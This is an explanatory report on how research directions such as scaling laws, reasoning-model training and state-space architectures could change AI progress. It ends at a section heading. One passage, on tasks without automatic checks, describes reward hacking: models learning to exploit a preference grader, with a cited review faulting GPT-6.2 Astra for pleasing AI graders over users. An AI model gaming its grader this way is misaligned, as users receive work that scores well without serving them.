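# How new research directions could change the course of AI progress, and how to plan for them

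## How today's AI systems are built, and what a new research direction could change

Most of the leading general-purpose AI systems, including OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, are built the same way. Developers take a very large neural network called a transformer, train it to predict text and other data that people have produced, refine it by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning), and let the finished model use extra computation while it works on a task. This approach has improved mainly through increases in scale. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026) that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020.

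A research direction is a programme of work that changes the architecture (the arrangement of computations inside the network), the training objective, the data or the way a system learns. Some directions have already changed the standard method for building AI systems, and others might. To judge a direction's value, we need to know something about how that method works and how fast it would improve without the new direction.

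### The transformer and attention

A neural network consists of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. In image models, for example, early layers come to detect edges, and deeper layers combine edges into objects (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*).

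A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate text one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it.

Attention lets one token's vector take in information from the others. For each token, the layer computes three more vectors, called the query, key and value. It scores the token's query against its own key and the key of each earlier token, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds up the corresponding values in those proportions. In "the judge closed her notebook", the vector for "her" can therefore draw heavily on the vector for "judge".

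The number of comparisons in attention grows with the square of the text's length. A text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million, while a prompt of one million tokens, which is a thousand times longer, needs about half a trillion, or a million times as many. Most of a transformer's other work grows only in proportion to length, so the quadratic term hardly matters for a short question but matters a great deal for a long document or a long-running software task.

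Users can see the difference in waiting times. In 2026, Epoch AI measured how long several commercial models took to produce their first token. For GPT-5.6 Sol, another 10,000 tokens of input lengthened the wait by 0.14 seconds for a prompt of 100,000 tokens and by 0.32 seconds for a prompt of one million. For Claude Sonnet 5, the increase was about 0.13 seconds at both lengths. Epoch AI infers from these timings that Anthropic relies much less on full attention, though network delays add noise to the measurements. So models called transformers already differ in an important respect.

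### Pretraining, post-training and frozen weights

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The network processes trillions of tokens, predicting the next token at each step. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token, so lower is better. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

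Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Developers train it further on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, both to match human preferences and, more recently, to improve reasoning on problems with checkable answers. These later stages used to need comparatively little compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop past human level, reports that over the last year they have begun to match and overtake pretraining in the compute they use.

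After training, developers freeze the weights, so using the model doesn't change them. A model that seems to learn a user's preferences during a conversation is reading them from its context, the text it receives as input. When that text is removed, the model loses the preferences unless an outside store adds them back. Retrieval from databases, software tools and inference-time compute (computation used while the trained model works on a task) all extend what the system can do without changing the weights.

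### The scaling law and the Chinchilla correction

The case for growing the recipe rests on a regularity known as a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its training compute, parameters or data. In its simplest form:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss, and C is the training compute, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because human text is partly unpredictable. The constant A sets the height of the curve above E, and the exponent α sets how steeply the curve falls. With an illustrative α of 0.05, ten times more compute multiplies the reducible loss, L − E, by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is an 11 percent reduction.

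This formula depends on how compute is divided between model size and training data. Training takes roughly C = 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. One term of the loss shrinks as N^(−a) and another as D^(−b). As C grows, the best split makes both terms shrink at the same rate, which gives a single power law in C with α = ab/(a + b). If a and b are about equal, N and D should each grow as the square root of C.

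Developers got this mix wrong at first. The scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 favoured very large models trained on relatively little data, so GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the error to runs that Kaplan's group had not trained to convergence. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but on four times as much data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

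The resulting rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, has held up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reran the analysis with three sets of figures for the models' sizes, which differ by as much as 15.2 percent, and the main results hardly changed. But the rule minimises only the cost of training. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) adds the cost of serving users and finds that, with enough requests, a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper overall. Developers now deliberately train on well over 20 tokens per parameter.

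### The supply of human text

If compute grows 5 times a year and data grows as the square root of compute, training sets must grow about 2.2 times a year. Bengio and colleagues report slightly faster growth, of 2.5 times a year. The stock of human writing grows far more slowly. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate that on current trends training sets will be as large as the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers overtrain their models.

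Training could continue after reaching the limit. Villalobos and colleagues list three ways to do this: using synthetic data generated by models or simulations, transferring learning from fields where data is more plentiful, and using methods that extract more from each token. Each has a known weakness or an open question. Training on a model's own output can degrade today's systems, although Genewein and colleagues think that high-fidelity simulations and interactive environments might supply better material. Researchers would also need to test how much video or sensor data improves a model's handling of language.

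Developers can also show the model the same text several times, but it learns less from a repeated token than from a new one, and eventually it memorises its training set and does worse on new text. Architecture makes some difference. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, trained networks on the same 100 million tokens ten times and compared using extra compute for a bigger network with using it to run the same block of layers repeatedly. Repeating the layers matched the bigger network's best loss with 2.2 times less compute. The experiment used far less text than Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, so it shows only that the text limit depends partly on the method.

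### Evolutions and paradigm shifts

Genewein and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change to how AI systems are built. An evolution is a change that a large research community is already pursuing with frontier-scale models. Their examples include much longer or unlimited context, continual learning (gaining skills after deployment without losing old ones) and training agents in interactive environments. A paradigm shift is a more dramatic departure, such as a completely new architecture or optimisation procedure, perhaps running on brain-like or analog hardware. They expect paradigm shifts to come when the present approach reaches its limits, and they say that predicting these shifts and their effects is "near impossible".

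That verdict is fair, but it follows partly from the definition. A line of work counts as an evolution once it has attracted enough researchers and large enough experiments to be forecast, so "paradigm shift" covers only what nobody can yet foresee. The boundary is also blurred, because world models, which predict how an environment will change, fall into both categories. Reliable internal world models are among the evolutions, while a move to explicit representations of them is a possible shift.

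The distinction is still useful to planners because they can track evolutions through experiments at several scales, while true shifts call for plans that don't depend on predicting which approach will succeed. Progress also doesn't require either one to arrive suddenly. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes, and a minor part to breakthroughs like the transformer.

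### The same curve for less compute

A better method most often lowers the constant A and leaves the exponent α unchanged. The standard measure of the improvement is the compute multiplier, which is how many times more training compute the old method would need to match the new one. When α does not change, the multiplier is the same at every scale and equals (A_old / A_new)^(1/α). With α at 0.05, a new method whose reducible loss is 11 percent lower has a multiplier of 10. Matching even a small improvement in loss takes much more compute because loss falls slowly as compute grows.

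A new method's compute multiplier can be converted into a head start, meaning the time the old method would need to catch up through growth in compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold multiplier gives a head start of ln 10 / ln 5, or about 1.4 years. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold for yearly growth, which puts the head start between 1.3 and 1.7 years. It is shorter against rivals who are also improving their algorithms. Genewein and colleagues combine hardware, spending and algorithms into growth of about tenfold a year in "effective compute", and at that rate a tenfold multiplier gives a head start of one year. If compute grew only twofold a year, the old method would need 3.3 years to catch up.

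Real multipliers have mostly been smaller than ten. The optimiser Muon, a newer procedure for updating weights, has a multiplier of about 1.4 over its predecessor AdamW in work that Chen and colleagues cite. That is worth about two and a half months of compute growth at today's rate. The Chinchilla correction, which came simply from realising that developers had been training the wrong size of model, was larger. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculates that it was worth 1.75 times the compute for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 times for models the size of Google's PaLM. The fourfold gain is worth about ten months of growth.

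### A steeper curve

A new method may instead raise α, in which case the gain depends on scale. Suppose, for illustration, that α rises from 0.05 to 0.06 and the irreducible loss stays the same. If the new method uses k times the compute at which the old and new curves cross, the old one needs k^1.2 times that compute to reach the same loss, so the multiplier is k^0.2.

| New method's compute, relative to the crossing point | Compute multiplier | Years from the crossing at 5x growth |
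|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.4 | before the crossing |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 7.2 |
| 10 billion | 100 | 14.3 |

A new method that improves faster with training compute than the current one can still perform worse at small scales, so a laboratory that ran only small trials would reject it. At 100,000 times the compute at which the two methods perform equally well, the new method provides the same gain as a constant tenfold increase in effective compute, and the gain keeps growing with scale. At the present rate, training compute takes about seven years to grow by a factor of 100,000.

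Researchers long assumed that architecture rarely changes the scaling exponent. Chen and colleagues dispute this with an experiment on "model growth", in which training starts with a shallower network and copies its middle layers partway through. They tuned each design separately at a range of sizes. The multiplier over a standard transformer rose from 1.30 at 10^18 FLOP to 1.55 at 10^20. A later model with 7.4 billion parameters, trained with eight times as much compute as the largest run used in the fit, had a slightly lower loss than predicted. The team projects a multiplier of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP.

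This is good evidence for a modest effect. Each tenfold rise in compute increased the multiplier by about 9 percent, compared with about 50 percent in the illustration above, and a multiplier of 2.7 is worth about seven months. The largest run in the experiment used about 400,000 times less compute than Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI lists. The result also depends on tuning. When Chen and colleagues gave one of their modified designs the standard transformer's settings, its advantage in the exponent disappeared. Poor tuning could therefore hide a real gain or, if it affects the baseline, create a false one.

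Larger changes may be possible where the architecture fits the structure of the problem. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites work on neural force fields, which are networks that predict the forces between atoms. In that work, building the symmetries of physics into the network changed the scaling exponents for parameters, data and compute, but language has no comparably convenient symmetry.

### Abilities out of the old method's reach

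Finally, a new direction may produce abilities that the old method would not reach at any practical scale. For example, an ability that required a million times more compute than today's largest training runs would take 8.6 years to reach if compute grew fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, and Bengio and colleagues put the compute for a current frontier run at about $500 million. By a rough calculation, the larger run would cost over $20 trillion if both trends continued.

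In the scaling formula, this effect would appear as a lower E. If a new method's loss falls below the old method's floor, the old method cannot match it with any amount of compute, so the compute multiplier has no finite value. Chen and colleagues assume this cannot happen, since they fit E on the standard transformer and use that value for every design. Some missing abilities would not show up in pretraining loss at all. For example, a model with frozen weights cannot store a newly practised skill in those weights, however well it predicts text.

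Such claims are hard to check because an ability can look new when it has only crossed a threshold. A model that gets nine steps of a ten-step problem right scores zero if the test marks only the final answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), cites research in which apparently sudden jumps turned into smooth improvement once the researchers scored probabilities instead of right-or-wrong answers. If an old method is improving smoothly, it may reach the same ability later, with an amount of compute that can be estimated from the scaling law.

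Forecasters of human-level AI disagree about whether the present approach has a ceiling of this kind, and Sarma and colleagues consider this arguably the central disagreement in such forecasts. One camp points out that scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude and sees no principled reason for them to fail, given incremental improvements. The other holds that current systems lack capacities such as causal reasoning, and its more pessimistic members doubt that these systems could even invent an architecture that has them. Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that the current approach is not enough, though they expect evolved versions of it to supply at least some of what is missing.

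Sarma and colleagues propose watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both camps expect such runs to score better on familiar benchmarks, so those scores will do little to show which camp is right. Performance on unfamiliar problems that need causal inference or many dependent steps would be more informative. Steady gains on these problems would support continued scaling, while brittle results despite the extra compute would support a change of architecture. However, nobody yet has a reliable test that separates real generalisation from skilful interpolation between training examples.

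## Reasoning models: the most recent change of direction

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it to do this by rewarding it for reaching correct answers that way. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and within six months DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had released their own. Epoch AI treats every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model in its analysis of trends. This is the best recent precedent for a research direction spreading from one laboratory to the whole industry.

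OpenAI published o1's results but not its training method. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published both when it released its R1 model in January 2025, so R1 is more useful for understanding how the method works.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with a pretrained model called DeepSeek-V3-Base. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer can check. Their first version, R1-Zero, saw no human examples of reasoning at this stage. Each training step went as follows:

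1. The model wrote 16 separate answers to each of 32 questions. Its instructions asked only for some reasoning followed by a final answer.
2. A program scored each answer. It compared mathematical results with the known solution, ran code against a set of tests, and gave a further reward for following the required format.
3. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compared each answer with the other 15. It subtracted the group's average reward from the answer's own reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation.
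4. The algorithm then made the tokens in above-average answers more probable and those in below-average answers less probable. Two safeguards limited how far the model could drift in one update and from an earlier copy of itself.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58, ignoring the reward for format. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time.

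Every token in an answer receives the answer's score, so habits that tend to lead to correct answers become more common. Over 10,400 steps and about 5.3 million answers, R1-Zero began to check its work and try alternative solutions, and its answers grew much longer, though the training did not reward length. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Some of that gain came from allowing longer answers. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped.

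R1-Zero was hard to read, mixed English with Chinese, and handled ordinary requests poorly. To make R1, the team went back to the base model and first trained it on a few thousand readable examples. After a round of reinforcement learning, they selected good outputs and combined them with other material into about 800,000 training examples, a figure given in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A final round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and safety. The extra stages mostly made the model pleasant to use. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, hardly more than R1-Zero, but it scored 87.6 percent on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, compared with 24.7 percent for R1-Zero.

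### Buying accuracy with longer answers

Reasoning models can also become more accurate by using more computation after training. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 percent of AIME problems with one attempt at each. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83 percent, and using a trained scoring model to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93 percent. R1-Zero's score rose similarly, from 77.9 to 86.7 percent, when Guo and colleagues took its most common answer.

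These returns diminish quickly. The last ten points of o1's improvement needed about 16 times as many answers as the step before. In OpenAI's charts, accuracy rises by roughly the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, both for reinforcement learning and for inference, when the model works on each problem. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared the two rates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) and estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute.

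This is partly because a right-or-wrong mark carries little information, as Ord argues in another 2025 essay. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, whereas R1-Zero could write 32,768 tokens and receive at most one bit of information about whether its answer was correct.

Inference-time compute is also a recurring cost. A developer pays for a training run once, but someone pays for long chains of thought every time they use the model. The price of a given result can still fall fast. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, beat its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This is the company's own comparison, but it suggests that a cost estimate based on o1 will not stay accurate for long.

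### How much of the speed-up came from reasoning?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, on a scale that gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best available score rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, about 90 percent faster. The 90 percent interval for the later rate is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier rate.

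The date makes it harder to credit reasoning models, because it falls five months before the release of o1-preview. Even the end of its 90 percent interval, 19 August 2024, is more than three weeks before the release.

Some of this mismatch probably comes from the method. Epoch AI required its two trend lines to meet, so the fit could not represent a sudden jump. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines instead and found growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The reasoning line was about 4.7 points above the other on the day o1-preview appeared, and the two lines cross in early February 2024 if extended backwards. A jump in September 2024 could therefore look like a change of slope several months earlier.

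But the same data suggest that progress had picked up without reasoning models. The best non-reasoning score barely moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then rose by 11 points over the following year, to GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year hides that change. The flat year partly reflects the time competitors needed to catch up with GPT-4, which was unusually far ahead when it appeared. Besides the initial jump, reasoning models added only about 3 points a year to the trend if the right baseline is 11 points a year, or about 8 if it is 6.

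DeepSeek's models provide a cleaner comparison because V3 and R1 share a base model. V3 scores 133.1 on the index and R1, released less than a month later, scores 139.7, a difference equal to about a year of progress at the slower rate. Epoch AI's estimates imply that R1 needed only 18 percent more training compute than V3, or about five weeks of growth at the industry's current pace. An update to V3 in March 2025 closed 4 points of the 6.6-point gap, so other improvements in post-training may explain part of R1's gain.

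I put more weight on that comparison than on the break in April, because the comparison shows a large effect from a small amount of compute, while the industry-wide trend mixes several changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the same caution, since reinforcement learning, longer inference and written chains of thought all expanded within a few months. Three of its four measures accelerated. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

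The faster trend has lasted. Epoch AI fitted a line to reasoning models up to June 2026, which projected a score of about 165 for early September. GPT-6 Astra, released then, scored 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time a human expert takes to complete tasks at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which implies 3.3-fold growth a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which implies 17-fold growth a year.

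The timing fits reasoning models better in METR's series, where Epoch AI places the acceleration in October 2024. The growth rate is less certain because it depends on which tasks METR uses. With its previous set, METR had estimated a doubling time of 109 days, or growth of about 10 times a year. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

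METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the best models have reached that range. The tasks mostly involve software, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do two days' work in any office job.

### Does the method have a ceiling?

Spending on reinforcement learning could grow especially fast at first because it began as a small share of training compute. A developer can increase a 1 percent share tenfold without adding much to the total bill. Once the share reaches half, spending on reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the whole budget. For this reason, the post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027. The Epoch index showed no such slowdown by September 2026, even though post-training's share was already large by then.

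Khatri, Madaan and colleagues tested how returns change with scale in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (October 2025). Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the accuracy before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute that produces half the possible gain from R₀ to A. B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B equal to 1, ten times C_mid yields 91 percent of the possible gain and a hundred times yields 99 percent, so another tenfold increase would add less than 1 percent of it.

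But the ceiling depends on the model and training recipe. Khatri and colleagues found that larger models and longer answers could raise it, while many popular changes to the algorithm only affected how quickly training approached it. They also predicted the result of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its early stages. A developer can therefore find out fairly early that a recipe is nearing its ceiling, and use the remaining compute to train a better base model.

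### New abilities or better use of old ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts.

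A base model that solves a problem in one of every 50 attempts, on average, has a 99 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 90 percent per attempt makes it far more useful, but the model could already find the solution. On this reading, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce good solutions it could already produce, but loses some of the rarer ones.

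DeepSeek's account partly supports Yue and colleagues. Guo and colleagues say that V3's pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and computer code, which let the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. Some web pages in the data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero's final training stage used no human demonstrations, but it started from a model that had already learned from this data.

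Two papers offer good replies to Yue's result. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach the correct numerical answer through bad reasoning. When they required the reasoning to be correct as well, the trained models kept their advantage. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. Yue's result therefore seems to hold for many short training runs on familiar mathematics, but not as a general limit.

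The distinction matters less to most users than to forecasters. Users who cannot check 256 answers need the first one to be right. Forecasters care because a method that only draws out existing abilities will stall unless pretraining keeps improving, while one that adds abilities might keep making progress even if pretraining does not.

### Work that no program can check

The evidence for rapid progress comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where automatic checks are easy. In writing, management or design, reinforcement learning needs a substitute for those checks. The usual substitute is a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer, but the model in training can learn to exploit the second model's mistakes. Guo and colleagues used such preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer training risked teaching the model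 to get higher scores without doing the task better.

That problem hasn't gone away. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a November 2026 review of GPT-6.2 Astra, the commentator thezvi complained that the model was very good at producing what an AI grader would reward and much worse at working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgement, but it describes the failure that DeepSeek was trying to avoid.

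In tests of paid work, AI agents have improved from a low base. The Remote Labor Index gives agents freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matches or beats the professional on 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent when the benchmark appeared. Some of that gain came from better software around the models, so it doesn't show exactly how much reasoning training transfers to paid work.

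Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its own index. The gap suggests that gains on checkable problems carry over to other work, but are considerably smaller there.

### What forecasters missed, and what the precedent can teach

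Forecasts made before reasoning models were generally too low for tasks whose answers can be checked. In a 2022 tournament, whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

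Simple trend lines from 2024 would have predicted badly too. Starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, growth at the old rate of 8.3 points a year would have taken the Epoch index to about 146 by June 2026, but the best model at that time scored 162.5. Starting from the same model's 19-minute time horizon, METR's seven-month doubling would have predicted about 100 minutes by November 2025, when METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes. The interval around that measurement runs from 109 minutes to over 20 hours, so the trend line was too low, but by an uncertain amount.

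Planners could have found earlier signs in the research. Studies from 2022 had already shown that models did better when asked to reason step by step, and reinforcement learning was a standard part of post-training. Nobody outside the laboratories could see how well the combination would work at scale. Once OpenAI had shown that it worked well, competitors caught up quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* puts o1's lead on the Epoch index at just over three months.

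This speed may not carry over to other directions. Reasoning training worked on models that developers already had, ran on the same chips, and needed little extra compute in DeepSeek's case. A replacement for the transformer would usually require a new pretraining run, and perhaps new software and hardware. Laboratories could also use mathematics to test quickly and convincingly whether reasoning training worked, but they would lack such a test for a direction aimed at robotics or long-term learning.

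We also can't infer from one success how often promising directions succeed. Reasoning models are the natural precedent because they changed the industry, but a fair estimate of the odds would have to count the methods that looked equally promising in 2022 and failed.

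## Replacing attention: state-space and hybrid models

Before the transformer, the standard language model was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory from each token to the next. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, instead keeps information about every earlier token. Several designs that now compete with attention return to a fixed-size memory. The gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers is a useful benchmark for how much another change of architecture could improve language models.

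### What the transformer was worth

Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to reach a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which improvements account for that reduction.

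They first removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time, including those to its normalisation, position encoding and optimiser, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. Their effects also overlapped, so although multiplying the separate results, including the switch from the LSTM, predicts a gain of 21.7 times, they measured only 7.9 times when they made all the changes together. Published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts layers (which send each token through a few of many sub-networks) bring the total to about 76 times, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

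Most of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied the scale. They trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and found a scaling exponent of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Extending the curves gives an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute. For a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, switching from the LSTM to an early transformer gives a 352-fold gain. They estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the switch accounts for 72 percent of that total, and the Chinchilla correction accounts for most of the rest.

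With those exponents, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4, a much larger gain than Chen and colleagues found for model growth.

The exact totals are much less certain than the pattern. By a rough calculation, the largest experimental run used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure extrapolates by a factor of about 65,000. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25 percent in either direction gives a total as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The LSTM may also have been poorly set up. It had one layer, its training passed corrections back through only 32 tokens at a time, and researchers have published little on how to scale LSTMs. But the estimate for 2017 is close to the factor of 60 that Ho and colleagues, using a different method, attribute to the same switch.

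These results conflict with the view of Genewein and colleagues that many small changes produced most of the gains. They also complicate the annual rates that forecasters use. Genewein and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and cite a newer estimate of sixfold, but Gundlach and colleagues show that such rates depend on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage when measured against ordinary transformers. Forecasters therefore can't assume that developers will improve on today's design at a rate measured against an obsolete one.

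In 2022, Tay and colleagues compared ten architectures and found that the best at one model size was not always the best at another. Most of the results below, both good and bad, come from models much smaller than frontier models, so they may not hold at larger sizes.

### State-space models and selection

A state-space model replaces attention's comparisons with a running summary of the text, called the state. For each token, the layer computes:

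h_t = A·h_(t−1) + B·x_t

y_t = C·h_t

Here x_t is the current token's vector, h_t is the state and y_t is the layer's output. A sets how much of the old state is kept, B sets what the new token adds, and C sets how the output is computed from the state. If the state were a single number and A were 0.9, a token's contribution would shrink to 35 percent after 10 more tokens and to 0.003 percent after 100. In real models the state holds many numbers, which fade at different rates.

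An LSTM has a similar loop, but it passes the state through nonlinear functions, so training has to finish each step before starting the next. The state-space update is linear, which lets us write it out in full:

h_t = B·x_t + A·B·x_(t−1) + A²·B·x_(t−2) + …

A chip can compute these terms in parallel during training. When the model generates text, it goes back to the step-by-step form, so each new token takes the same amount of computation no matter how much text came before it.

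This basic version is limited because A and B never change. If the text introduces a name and then continues with a page of filler, the filler pushes the name out of the state at the usual rate. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, computes the update from the current token, so A and B become A_t and B_t. Researchers call this selection. At a filler word, the model can set A_t close to 1 and B_t close to 0, which leaves the state almost unchanged. At a change of subject, it can set A_t close to 0 to clear the state.

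### Linear attention and the delta rule

Linear attention arrives at almost the same design from the other side. Ordinary attention exponentiates the match between a query and each key, then divides by the total. This ties every weight to the current query, so the model has to keep all the earlier keys and values. Linear attention skips that step and uses the raw match as the weight. The layer can then add each key–value pair to a single matrix S as it arrives and discard the pair:

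S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t·v_tᵀ

o_t = S_tᵀ·q_t

This plain version never removes anything, so old pairs interfere with new ones. A design called DeltaNet first looks up what S already returns for the new key, then writes only the correction. Mathematically, this is one step of gradient descent on the state, an idea it shares with memory modules that learn during use. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also forgets, and it has a separate rate for each of the key's 128 components:

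S_t = (I − β_t·k_t·k_tᵀ)·Diag(α_t)·S_(t−1) + β_t·k_t·v_tᵀ

Diag(α_t) fades the old contents. The bracket then erases what the matrix holds under the new key, and the last term writes the new value. The number β_t, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the update erases and writes.

### Memory for a long conversation

Moonshot's largest model, Kimi K3, has 93 attention layers, of which 69 use KDA and 24 use full attention. codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, works out its memory needs from the published configuration. Each full-attention layer stores 1,152 bytes per token, even after compressing its keys and values. Each KDA layer stores about 3.4 megabytes in total, however long the text is. From these figures we can compare K3 with two hypothetical versions of itself:

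| Tokens in the conversation | All 93 layers full attention | K3's mixture | All 93 layers KDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.11 GB | 0.26 GB | 0.31 GB |
| 100,000 | 10.7 GB | 3.0 GB | 0.31 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 107 GB | 27.9 GB | 0.31 GB |

At a million tokens, the mixture saves 79 gigabytes of memory for each conversation, which a server can use to handle more conversations at once. Below about 2,900 tokens, K3's design uses more memory than full attention would. The mixture can never reduce memory use by more than a factor of 3.9, because the memory used by the 24 full-attention layers keeps growing with the length of the conversation.

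### Why exact recall suffers

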